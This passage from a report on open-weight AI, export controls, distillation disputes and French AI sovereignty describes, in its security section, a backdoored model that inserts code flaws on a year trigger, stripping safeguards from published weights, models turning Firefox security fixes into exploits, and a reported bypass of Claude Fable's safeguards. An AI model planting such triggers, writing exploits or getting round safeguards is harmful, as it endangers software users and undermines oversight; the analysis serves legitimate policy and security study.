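Rivals can also build on published weights directly. TNG, a German consultancy, merged the weights of several DeepSeek models into new ones. OpenRouter is a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through one account. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenRouter's customers ran 1.13 trillion tokens through TNG's models in the year to November 2025, compared with 0.92 trillion through Moonshot's own models. Lambert thinks such borrowing helps Chinese developers in particular, because they build openly on one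 another's work while American engineers trade secrets privately.

Open weights give users only partial independence, because they still need chips and depend on the developer for the next model. Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed, which disappointed anyone who had built a product on Qwen's open models expecting always to get the best one.

### Why followers publish more than leaders

Publishing a model costs its developer the profit it would have made from customers who now run the model themselves or rent it elsewhere. That profit is large for the company with the best model, which can charge a high price because nobody else sells anything as good, and smaller for a follower. For example, the investment firm Wing's *China's Open-Weight Takeover* (2026) reports that by May 2026 DeepSeek handled about 17% of the tokens used by customers of the web company Vercel but received only about 1% of their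 spending. Each DeepSeek token therefore brought in roughly a twentieth as much as other developers' tokens did on average.

In return for publishing its weights, a developer behind the leaders gets attention. Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed, and so few people used it that the company decided to publish the weights of later ones, according to Interconnected. Almost nobody in the United States had heard of Moonshot until programmers began using those models. Publishing weights also helps Chinese developers reach companies abroad, many of which will not send confidential data to servers a Chinese developer controls but may be willing to run its model on their own servers or an American cloud.

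Publishing weights also lets a company short of chips reach more users. Moonshot temporarily stopped accepting new customers after it launched K3 because it could not serve them all. When it publishes the weights, hosting companies run the model on their own chips, including Nvidia chips that Moonshot could not legally import. Export controls still limit what Moonshot can train, but they do little to limit how many people outside China can use its published models.

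Openness also helps companies recruit. Liang Wenfeng told 36Kr in 2024 that engineers take pride in seeing others follow their work, and that publishing makes a company more attractive to them. An open model can become a standard too, because researchers learn how the model they experiment on behaves, and their tools then work best with its successors. Qwen has replaced Meta's Llama as the standard model for this work.

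Some companies publish their models because they make their money from other products. Nvidia sells more chips if good models are free, and Alibaba can use Qwen to attract customers to its cloud business, where revenue grew by 34% to 158 billion yuan in the 2026 financial year. Demand for cloud computing has also grown quickly for companies without popular open models, so this growth does not by itself prove that the method works, although Wing treats it as proof. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) reports that Amazon optimised Ergo for its own chips. Customers who like the model therefore have a reason to rent Amazon's machines.

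If followers publish because they have little to lose, they should become less open as they catch up, and there are signs that they do. Moonshot set stricter terms for K3 than for K2. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under an MIT licence in June and added its security review to GLM-5.3 in August. Alibaba kept its newest model closed, and ByteDance, which has a huge app business, also keeps its best models closed. DeepSeek is an exception so far, since it still uses the MIT licence after taking outside investment.

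### How widely people use open models

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face. Downloads of Chinese models overtook those of American models in late July 2025. Between late 2023 and March 2026, Chinese models were downloaded 1.15 billion times, American models 723 million times and European models 163 million times. The count has no category for Canada, so it does not show Cohere's share.

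Qwen alone accounted for 942 million downloads, more than four fifths of the Chinese total. Most downloads on the site are of small models. Any request for a model file counts as a download, so a company whose automatic tests fetch a small model every night adds one each night, while a bank that copies a large model once and uses it for a year adds only one. Six small Qwen3 models had about as many downloads in February 2026 as all the models of OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax together. When Lambert and Brand compared large models with others of similar size and age, two American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, did best, with 17 to 20 times the expected downloads. DeepSeek V3.2 had fewer than expected.

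Derived models are better evidence of influence, because someone had to adapt the original model to make them. Chinese models were the basis of 10% of new derived models in November 2023 and 70% in February 2026. Europe's share fell from 58% in January 2024, when Mistral's early models were popular, to 4%. However, the count includes any derived model with more than five downloads, so many may have hardly any users.

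OpenRouter's records show which models people use. Aubakirova and colleagues, who work for OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, found that open-weight models handled about a third of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025. Chinese open models averaged 13% over the year but reached nearly 30% in some weeks. Wing puts the Chinese share at about 61% in May 2026, or 56% by a narrower count. In July the five most-used models were all Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. In August Mozilla counted eight open models in the top ten, seven of them Chinese.

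But OpenRouter's customers are not typical. They can switch models by changing one line of code, and about half of the classified traffic is programming, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026). Both facts favour cheap models that are good at code. OpenRouter also accounts for only a small part of total AI usage. It handled 164 trillion tokens a week in October 2026, up from 12 billion in February 2024. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, a single model-hosting company, was already processing more than 40 trillion a day in August, or at least 280 trillion a week. ByteDance's Doubao, a closed model, handles about three times as much as Fireworks.

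In a 2026 survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 50% of developers who used open or closed models used both, 29% used only open ones and 21% only closed ones. Open models were used in finished products 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. This finding goes against the interests of Mozilla, which campaigns for open source, and is more believable for that reason. The most common complaints were the cost of computing (27%), security and compliance (26%) and maintenance (24%), while only 17% complained that the models were not good enough.

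Chinese open models probably lead among programmers who choose by price and can switch easily. The models' developers are still far behind in revenue, which pays for the next round of training.

### American and Chinese policy on open weights

America's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, endorses open models. It argues that they help start-ups and researchers, and have "geostrategic value" because they could become world standards in business and science. The plan lets each developer decide whether to publish its models' weights. Two weeks later, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since 2019, but kept its best models closed.

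More American releases followed in 2026. In July, the start-up Thinking Machines published a model that customers can adapt extensively, and Meta released Muse Spark Open. In early October, Reflection AI, in which Nvidia has invested about $800 million, released Beam, a model with 501 billion weights. Amazon followed with Ergo on 1 December, saying that customers had asked for an open-weight model from an American provider, according to Mzekandaba's *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* (2026). Amazon reports that Ergo scored 65% on the company's private software tests, against 59% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but 21% against Kimi's 36% on a public test of scientific computing. Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights and a licence that Amazon wrote itself, according to *Ergo launch* (2026), a page in the software directory TrustList.

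The US government is less comfortable with open models from China. After Moonshot launched K3 in July, officials considered limits on government purchases and warnings about cybersecurity. The year before, the Commerce Department had examined putting Chinese AI laboratories on the Entity List, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). Uko (2026) emphasises in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that a ban would be hard to enforce because the weights are already on many computers. By mid-October the government had imposed no general ban. Bills in Congress would keep Chinese models out of federal agencies and the military, and one would also cover models derived from them, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. If most new derived models have a Chinese base, that provision could affect a lot of American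 software.

Moonshot's new licence may have made it easier for the US government to restrict use of its models, as Interconnected argues. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has argued that courts might treat a plain download as an exempt transfer of information. But an American cloud company that signs a revenue-sharing contract with Moonshot is clearly doing business with a Chinese firm, which the government has several established ways to forbid.

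China's government supports open source in its planning documents. The AI Plus plan of August 2025 calls for open-source AI communities and encourages universities to give students credit for contributing to open-source projects. Beijing's draft export controls also exempt technology that is already public. But the policy does not oblige companies to publish, as Alibaba and ByteDance show. State media treat American talk of banning Chinese models as a sign of weakness. The Global Times article *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026) quotes Chinese experts who predict that restrictions would backfire.

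Each government therefore favors open weights when they spread its own country's technology. The American government is in a more awkward position because the country's most capable developers earn their money from closed models, and many American companies have come to rely on cheap Chinese open-weight models.

### Whether open models are a security risk

Running a Chinese model is different from using a Chinese service, though political debate often confuses the two. The DeepSeek app sends a user's questions to DeepSeek, but a company that runs the downloaded weights on its own server sends nothing to China unless someone has set up the surrounding software to do so. The remaining risks come from what the model writes and what it enables people to do.

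Censorship is one of these, because Chinese rules on political content shape how developers train their models. In 2025, CAISI ran DeepSeek's downloaded weights, so filters in the app could not have affected the results, and found that the models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives about four times as often as American models did. But people who have the weights can retrain a model. In February 2025, the American search company Perplexity released a version of R1 that answered questions the original had refused. A slight slant across thousands of ordinary answers is harder to find than a refusal, which is easy to notice and correct.

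Hidden flaws are a more serious worry for companies that use models to write software. In a 2024 experiment, Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. An outside tester who never mentioned 2024 would have missed it. A developer could in principle plant a similar flaw in a model it publishes.

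The nearest thing to a real example comes from the security company CrowdStrike, which reported in November 2025 that about 19% of the code R1 wrote had serious flaws, rising to 27% when the request mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely an unintended effect of political training than deliberate sabotage.

Supporters of open weights reply that outsiders can at least look for such problems. CrowdStrike and CAISI could run as many tests as they liked without the developer knowing. Users of a closed model have to trust its developer, who can also change it without telling them. This is a fair point, but weights are harder to inspect than ordinary source code because nobody can read through a trillion numbers, and a test finds only what the tester thinks to try. Publishing the training data would help, but the popular open-weight developers mostly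 withhold it.

Misuse is the strongest objection to publication, because anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards. Defenders usually reply that only the marginal risk should count, meaning the harm an open model makes possible beyond what people could already do with closed models, search engines and textbooks. Lambert's *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List* (2026) cites a 2024 paper by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and others that found little added risk from text models, and an essay by Florian Brand arguing that people regularly get around the safeguards of closed models. Marginal risk is the right measure, but the 2024 finding is out of date because the models of that time could do very little serious hacking on their own.

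### Moonshot's cuts and Epoch AI's exploit study

Moonshot noticed that Kimi got better at finding and exploiting software flaws with more post-training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Maier relays the company's explanation that some of the ability came from security material in the general training data and some from security tasks in reinforcement learning. Before publishing K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

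It then measured the effect on an internal test in which the model has to turn recently disclosed flaws in real software into working attacks, with three attempts at each.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

Few developers publish a comparison like this. The cuts raised the share of tasks the model failed from 9.5% to 19%, but left it far better at hacking than K3. Maier considers the effect "more modest than the framing suggests", and Britain's AI Security Institute later found that the released model matched Claude Mythos 5 on simulated networks. Moonshot's stated aim was to keep open models from advancing the limit of what AI can do in hacking, which is narrower than making the model harmless. It said that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had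 been public for at least three months. By its own figures, the cuts also moved K3.1 Pro from above the best open rival on this test to below it.

The test is Moonshot's own, and outsiders cannot repeat it. The cuts also may not last, because someone with the weights and enough chips could retrain the model on security material. Criminals who can't afford that might still use a cheaper method that adjusts only a small set of added weights.

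Epoch AI published a more concrete warning on 29 October. Its researchers studied the period after Firefox's developers publish the code for a security fix but before users receive the update. The published code reveals where the flaw is. GLM-5.3, Z.ai's open-weight model, turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. The attacks required only one click from the victim.

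The best closed models could very likely do the same, since open models trail them in hacking by about half a year. But a closed model's developer can watch for such requests and ban the customer. Nobody can monitor or ban a person running GLM-5.3 on private machines, and the security review in its licence applies only to very large companies, which are not the likely attackers.

Moonshot argues that open models also help defenders, such as small teams that maintain old code no one has ever checked for flaws. Defenders can use closed models to find and repair flaws in the months before open models gain the same hacking ability, as the organisations that received Claude Mythos Preview in April were meant to do. This helps a large company with a security team and automatic updates much more than a hospital or town council that installs updates a year late.

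## Controls on the models themselves

Chip controls limit what a country can train, but they do not restrict access to models that already exist. Unlike a chip withheld from a buyer, a model can escape its owner's control while the owner still has it. Someone can send or steal the model's weights. A customer abroad can use the model through its interface without receiving the weights. A foreign rival can train its own model on the answers, and a foreign company can buy the developer. Governments and developers have tried to block each of these routes.

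### Licences for weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 set chip quotas and also added model weights to the Commerce Control List. A company would have needed a licence to send a model's weights abroad if training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations. Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* explains that this applied only to closed models, whose weights the public can't download. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes a further exemption for any closed model trained with less compute than the most advanced open-weight model, so the limit would have risen whenever someone published a larger open-weight model.

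Both exemptions made sense, since withholding a closed model achieves little if the buyer can download one just as good. But they would also have let a Chinese developer loosen an American control by publishing a big enough model.

The larger difficulty was that compute is a poor guide to capability. The limit looks like this against the estimates given earlier:

| Model | Estimated training compute | Multiple of the limit | Would its weights have needed a licence? |
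|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5 | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 0.66 | No |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 0.10 | No, and they are public |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.03 | No, and they are public |

Training V3 took only a thirtieth of the compute limit, so even an American company that had built it and kept it closed could have sent the weights anywhere. GPT-5 is a more awkward case for the rule. If Epoch AI's speculative estimates are about right, the limit would have covered Grok 4 but not GPT-5, which is slightly stronger.

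A fixed limit also covers less each year as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency improves fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in January 2025 would take about 6 × 10²⁴ two years later. BIS could have lowered the limit every year, but the link to open-weight models could only raise it. A limit based on test scores would follow capability more closely, though developers can influence the scores.

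Since BIS repealed the rule in November 2026, no entry on the list has covered model weights as such.

### Refusing service

Developers can refuse customers even when no law requires it. OpenAI began blocking access to its API in mainland China and Hong Kong in July 2024. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, according to its post *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Since September 2025, its ban has also covered any company more than half owned from China, wherever that company operates. The policy excludes a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance, but a Chinese citizen who works for a bank in Paris can use the bank's account.

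In April 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to chosen organisations because the model was so good at hacking. These organisations were to use it to find and repair flaws in their own software. Most American companies could not use the model, nor could French and Canadian companies outside the group.

On 12 June, three days after Claude Fable 5 went on general sale, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreigner access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). It reportedly followed a warning from another American company that researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards. Anthropic could not identify which users were foreigners at short notice, so it shut off both models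 for everyone, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

The Diffusion Rule would have largely exempted France and Canada, but the June order exempted no country. On 26 June the department allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Their foreign staff could use it too, but Canadian power companies still could not. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 the same day and, at the government's request, initially limited it to a small group of vetted partners. French and Canadian firms could still use older American models, which neither restriction affected.

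The department lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in its models and to report malicious use, according to The Express Tribune's *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement. The interruption lasted under three weeks, but foreign customers now know that they can suddenly lose access to the best American models for reasons unrelated to them.

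The order's legality is doubtful. US export rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export, known as a deemed export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that using a model is probably not a release, because the user sends a prompt and gets text back without seeing the weights or code. Commerce could reply that a rival can reconstruct much of a model's ability from enough answers, but the deemed-export rule excludes compiled programs even though an engineer can, with effort, partly reconstruct their source code. Mayer Brown adds that Commerce restricted all foreigners worldwide under a provision about military intelligence in a few named countries.

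Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, and the department withdrew the order a week later. BIS avoided the problem in its November rule on rented computing power by licensing the chip rather than the rental.

Restricting access to a model can delay the spread of its abilities, and there is now some evidence of how long. In May, Amodei estimated that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities, Axios reported. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 in UK AISI's simulated attacks, became downloadable seven months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. The organisations given access therefore had about half a year to repair their software before anyone with enough chips could run a comparable model.

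### How distillation works

Researchers call the stronger model in distillation the teacher and the one that learns from its outputs the student. Ordinary text shows a model only which token came next. A teacher gives a probability for every possible token. After "the capital of Australia is", it might give Canberra 92%, Sydney 4% and Melbourne 1%, which also tells the student which mistakes are nearly right. In the full method, the student's error at each position is

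−Σ p(token) × ln q(token),

where p is the teacher's probability, q is the student's, and the sum runs over all tokens. The error is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match.

A company usually has those probabilities only for its own models. A rival that buys access gets finished text, which it can use as training examples, much like answers written by paid experts. It can also have the stronger model write practice problems or grade the weaker model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Grading by a model is especially valuable for tasks where no program can check the answer, because the method DeepSeek used for R1 was weak on those tasks.

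Anthropic itself calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method", and developers routinely use it to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. DeepSeek's licence explicitly allows anyone to distil R1. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model in breach of the competitor's terms of service. Fortune (2026) questioned where standard industry practice begins.

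### What OpenAI and Anthropic allege

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Developer | Exchanges | What Anthropic says they were after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents, tool use, coding, data analysis, vision |
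| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

Anthropic says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched the Moonshot accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax while the company was still collecting data, and says MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. That month, OpenAI alleged to the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect outputs systematically, according to Just Security.

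Outsiders cannot check most of this because the evidence is in the companies' own logs. DeepSeek's figure is also small enough that it could have come from ordinary programming work. A hundred programmers who each sent Claude 50 requests a day would pass 150,000 in a month, and because Anthropic bans Chinese companies, they would have needed false accounts even for ordinary work. Anthropic says the requests were too repetitive and coordinated to be ordinary work. That explanation is much harder to believe for MiniMax's 13 million requests.

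DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the charge in material published with the *Nature* version of the R1 paper in September 2025. Its researchers said that they had not deliberately put OpenAI's outputs into V3's pre-training data, but that web pages they collected contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. This reply does not cover later models or the Claude accounts. Critics of the American companies point out that these companies also trained on other people's writing without asking. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. This history weakens the companies' moral complaint about distillation, but it does not affect whether distillation helps Chinese developers catch up.

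David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said in January 2025 that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, and in April the House committee called it highly likely. The clearest legal claim is breach of contract, which is difficult to enforce against a company in Hangzhou. A copyright claim is also uncertain, because it is unclear whether anyone owns the copyright in text that a model wrote. The November rule on rented chips may do more to limit distillation, if Anthropic is right that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips.

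### How much distillation could explain

Anthropic argues that the rapid progress of these Chinese developers depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Its figures show how much the developers queried Claude, but not how much they gained from the answers.

If an exchange averages 2,000 tokens, DeepSeek collected roughly 300 million tokens, or about 0.001% of the 33 trillion it used to pre-train V4-Pro. MiniMax's 26 billion would be less than 0.1% of a run that size. Distillation on this scale can't have supplied the broad knowledge that a model gains in pre-training. It also doesn't explain engineering such as V3's compressed memory, which works for reasons anyone can check.

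Post-training needs far fewer examples. In the R1 paper, DeepSeek's researchers trained a small Qwen model on about 800,000 examples produced with R1, and it scored 72.6% on the AIME 2024 mathematics test. The same model reached only 47.0% when they used reinforcement learning instead of R1's examples. DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges are about a fifth as many as the R1 examples, and MiniMax's alleged 13 million are about 16 times as many. However, one exchange in agent work is often a single step in a long task. At 30 steps a task, MiniMax would have collected about 430,000 tasks.

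Distillation could explain a good part of a Chinese model's skill at coding and agent work, but much less of its other abilities. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without worked examples, which shows that a developer can also get far without distillation. An estimate reportedly made by DeepSeek's own researchers would put the gain from distillation at three to six months of progress.

Distillation will be hard to stop, because an answer that is useful to a paying customer is also useful as a training example. Anthropic has tightened its checks on new accounts, shares technical evidence with other developers and is working on ways to make Claude's outputs less useful for training. These measures make distillation harder, but they can't prevent a Chinese developer from learning from strong open-weight models, including American ones.

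### China's draft export list

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) and science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the list of those that Chinese companies may not export or may export only under licence. Twenty-three concern AI, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The public could comment until 15 November.

The draft bans some exports outright. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists among them the core technology of large models trained on the most sensitive national data, and of agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, reports that the draft also bans exports of technology for AI that writes and mutates malicious code, while exporting AI that helps people find software flaws would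 need a licence.

For large models in general, the core technology would need a licence if the model meets any one of three tests reported by the magazine Nanfengchuang (2026):

- training took at least 10²⁶ operations
- the model has at least 2 trillion weights
- its capability ranks among the world's top ten

The first test uses the same threshold as the abandoned American rule, but the other two cover models that it would miss. DeepSeek V4-Pro falls below the compute and size thresholds, so it would be covered only because of its ranking, which the magazine puts in the top ten. Indexes rank models differently, so officials will have to choose one. Agents have separate tests, such as breaking a job into 20 or more steps or running at least 60 agents together, with minimum success rates. These numbers will soon be out of date, and the ministry has promised to remove technologies that are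 no longer advanced, according to answers carried by Ifeng (2026).

As in the American rule, technology that is already public is exempt, which frees V4-Pro and the published Qwen models. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 has over 2 trillion weights and is closed, so it gets no such exemption. What a developer of a restricted model would have to do depends on how the model reaches foreigners:

| Route abroad | Treatment in the draft |
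|---|---|
| Answers through a programming interface, website or app | Not covered |
| A light version on the user's own device | Not covered |
| The full model in the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Publication of the model as open source | Automatic licence |
| The full model in a foreign customer's data centre | Ordinary licence |

Alibaba could therefore sell customers in Paris answers from its closed model Qwen4-Max without a licence, but would probably need one to install the model on a French bank's servers. In June the US government had taken the opposite view on selling answers, treating an answer sent to a foreigner as an export.

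The exemption covers only technology "already" in the public domain, so a developer that wants to publish a new restricted model would be exporting it and would have to apply for a licence first. The licence would be automatic, and the ministry says approval would be practically immediate. But the government would still learn what a company is about to publish, and officials could later make approval less automatic. American export law does not require companies to apply before publishing weights.

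The draft is milder than some developers may have feared. In July regulators had discussed limits on overseas transfers with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai), according to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026). The talks also covered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). US officials were considering limits on Chinese models at the same time, and Trivium China Podcast described the two governments as squeezing the models "from opposite ends of the pipeline". Chinese developers need foreign customers, which probably explains why the ministry did not restrict interfaces and apps.

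An interim measure took effect at once and applies until the final list comes into force. It requires companies to register before transferring ownership of a listed technology abroad, licensing it for use there or coming under foreign control. They must name the recipient, the country, the purpose and the expected price. Moonshot published the 2.8-trillion-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, while the measure was in force. A public licence arguably permits use abroad, so Moonshot may have had to register first.

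### Takeovers and travel

A foreign buyer can get a model, its code and its developers in one transaction. Manus, which became known for its AI agent in spring 2025, moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore that summer. In December Meta announced it would buy the company for $2–2.5 billion. Nanfengchuang reports that Chinese ministries began an investigation within two weeks, and that in April 2026 the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it. Manus confirmed in August that it was independent again.

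The case shows that China's government does not regard a company as foreign merely because it has moved abroad. New rules on Chinese investment abroad took effect on 1 July, and the October announcement makes a change to foreign control a reason to register. This also makes it harder for a Chinese laboratory to escape US chip controls by moving its headquarters to Singapore. The laboratory might pass the US test for a foreign company but still need Beijing's permission to move its technology.

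Beijing has also tried to keep skilled people at home, though less openly. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear they would reveal secrets. Two weeks later The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had handed in their passports and could not travel abroad freely. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, so it is hard to tell how many people the limits cover, or whether the government or the employer imposed them in each case.

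## Sovereign AI and the French case: Mistral

In June 2026, a US order cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models. This strengthened an argument French politicians had made for years, that a country relying on foreign AI can lose access to it through a decision it has no say in. Sovereign AI is AI that a country can keep using and governing even if foreign firms or governments stop cooperating, though ministers and sales departments also use the term for much weaker arrangements.

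### A test for sovereign AI

Suppose that every foreigner involved in an AI system stopped cooperating tomorrow. One can then go through what the system depends on, layer by layer:

- **Chips.** Could the country keep its chips running, replace them and add more?
- **Data centre and energy.** Who owns the building, and could a foreigner cut off its power?
- **Weights.** Does somebody in the country hold a copy that they may lawfully run and alter?
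- **Data.** Can foreigners read what users type in, and could the country train a successor with the data it has?
- **Capital and ownership.** Could foreign shareholders sell the developer, redirect it or leave it short of money?
- **Law.** Which governments can order the developer or the host to hand over data or stop the service?

For most layers, the effect of a cutoff can be measured by how long the customer can carry on afterward. A customer who reaches a closed model through an interface can lose it the same day, as Anthropic's customers did. A customer whose chip supply stops can carry on for several years, until the chips wear out or become too slow to be useful.

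A country can be sovereign in this sense without making everything at home. No country makes everything it needs for advanced AI, and even American developers depend on Taiwanese chip factories and Dutch lithography machines. A country can also protect itself with stockpiles, several competing suppliers or a downloaded copy of a model.

Hosting data in France does not by itself provide sovereignty. A French ministry that uses an American model in Microsoft's Paris data centre keeps its files in France, but the US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American courts demand data from companies under US jurisdiction wherever they store it. In June 2025 a Microsoft France executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that such data would never go to American authorities without French consent. The ministry would also lose access to the model if the US government restricted it, even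 if the model ran on a server in France.

A French bank that runs DeepSeek's weights on its own servers is in a better position than the ministry, but it still depends on DeepSeek for new models and on Nvidia for new chips.

Companies that sell sovereign AI tend to define it by what the customer controls. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* defines it as control over data, models, computing power and the systems in daily use. That list is reasonable for a bank, but it leaves out who makes the chips, who owns the supplier and which courts can give the supplier orders, which matter more to a government. This definition also allows Mistral to sell sovereignty abroad. In August 2026, Mistral (2026) announced a collaboration with HUMAIN, a Saudi AI company, to support "sovereign AI" in Saudi Arabia. By the layered test, the Saudis would gain control over data and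 computing power but take on a French supplier.

### French strategy since 2018

France's first AI strategy followed a March 2018 report by Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament. Villani feared that Europe would become dependent on American and Chinese technology companies. He proposed paying public researchers better, sharing more data, and concentrating on health, transport, the environment and defence. President Emmanuel Macron promised about €1.5 billion of public money up to 2022. Some of it went to new research institutes and to a public supercomputer, Jean Zay. In 2022, an international group of researchers used Jean Zay to train BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters.

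The second phase came under France 2030, a €54 billion industrial investment plan launched in October 2021. The government put the AI part at about €2.2 billion over five years, including private contributions, with more than a third for education and training. These sums were enough for a research policy but not for developing frontier models. In March 2024 a government commission, whose members included Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, recommended spending €5 billion a year for five years. France already had a large budget deficit, and the government turned mainly to private investors.

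At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Macron announced €109 billion of investment pledges, mostly for data centres. The United Arab Emirates promised €30–50 billion, the Canadian investment firm Brookfield €20 billion, the British-based cloud company Fluidstack €10 billion and Amazon €6 billion. The French telecoms group Iliad promised €3 billion. Most of the pledged money was therefore foreign, and an Amazon data centre in France is on French soil but under American ownership. Such data centres still have some value for sovereignty, because the French state can regulate equipment on its territory and requisition it in an emergency, which it cannot do with a server in Virginia.

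Reliable totals for what investors have actually spent are hard to find. The largest project, a 1.4-gigawatt campus at Fouju, south-east of Paris, was not due to start operating until 2028. ChatAI's *Mistral Brings New AI Infrastructure Online as France Expands Its AI Footprint* (June 2026) described the country as moving from planning to deployment, and its main example of a finished site was Mistral's, at 44 megawatts. On the rough assumption that a gigawatt of AI data centre costs about $40 billion including chips, €109 billion would pay for around 3 gigawatts, and Mistral's site is about 1.5% of that.

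Macron's main selling point was electricity. Nuclear reactors produce about two thirds of France's power, and in 2024 the country exported a record 89 terawatt-hours more than it imported. A 1-gigawatt data centre running all year uses 8.8 terawatt-hours, so the surplus could in principle supply ten of them. But the surplus is smallest on cold winter evenings, and it disappeared in 2022 when corrosion forced the operator, EDF, to shut many reactors. New lines and substations also take years to build, so EDF has offered developers land next to existing high-voltage connections. France's planned new reactors will not produce power before the late 2030s.

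Nuclear power does well on the energy layer of the test. France imports its uranium, but the fuel is compact and a reactor runs for a year or more between refuellings, so a foreign supplier could not quickly cause a blackout. However, cheap and steady power does not reduce the need for imported chips, which cost far more than the electricity they use.

### Mistral from 2023 to 2026

Three French researchers founded Mistral in April 2023. Mensch came from Google DeepMind, while Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix came from Meta, according to *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026). Lample and Lacroix had just helped build Meta's first Llama model. The founders had studied in France but learned to train large models in the Paris offices of American companies.

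Investors put in €105 million within weeks. In September 2023 the company released Mistral 7B, a small model that beat larger ones, by posting only a download link. Mixtral followed in December, and a second round that month raised €385 million at a valuation of about $2 billion. Both models had the permissive Apache licence, so hosting companies could sell access to them without paying Mistral, and the hosts soon undercut one another.

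In February 2024 Mistral changed course by keeping the weights of its new flagship model, Mistral Large, private and offering the model through Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft also invested $16 million, which was to convert into shares at the next funding round, according to IT Pro's *Microsoft’s Mistral AI partnership has EU regulators concerned*. The sum was less than 1% of Mistral's valuation. The European Commission said it would analyse the agreement, but EU merger rules apply only if one company gains "decisive influence" over another. The political damage was greater, because France had argued a few months earlier for lighter rules on general-purpose models in the EU AI Act, partly to protect an independent European developer, and some members of the European Parliament felt misled.

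The table follows the licences of Mistral's main models from then on.

| Model | Released | Weights and licence |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B | September and December 2023 | Public, Apache 2.0 |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | Private |
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | Public, research only without a paid licence |
| Mistral Medium 3 | May 2025 | Private |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | Public, Apache 2.0 |
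| Mistral Medium 3.5 | April 2026 | Public, modified MIT |
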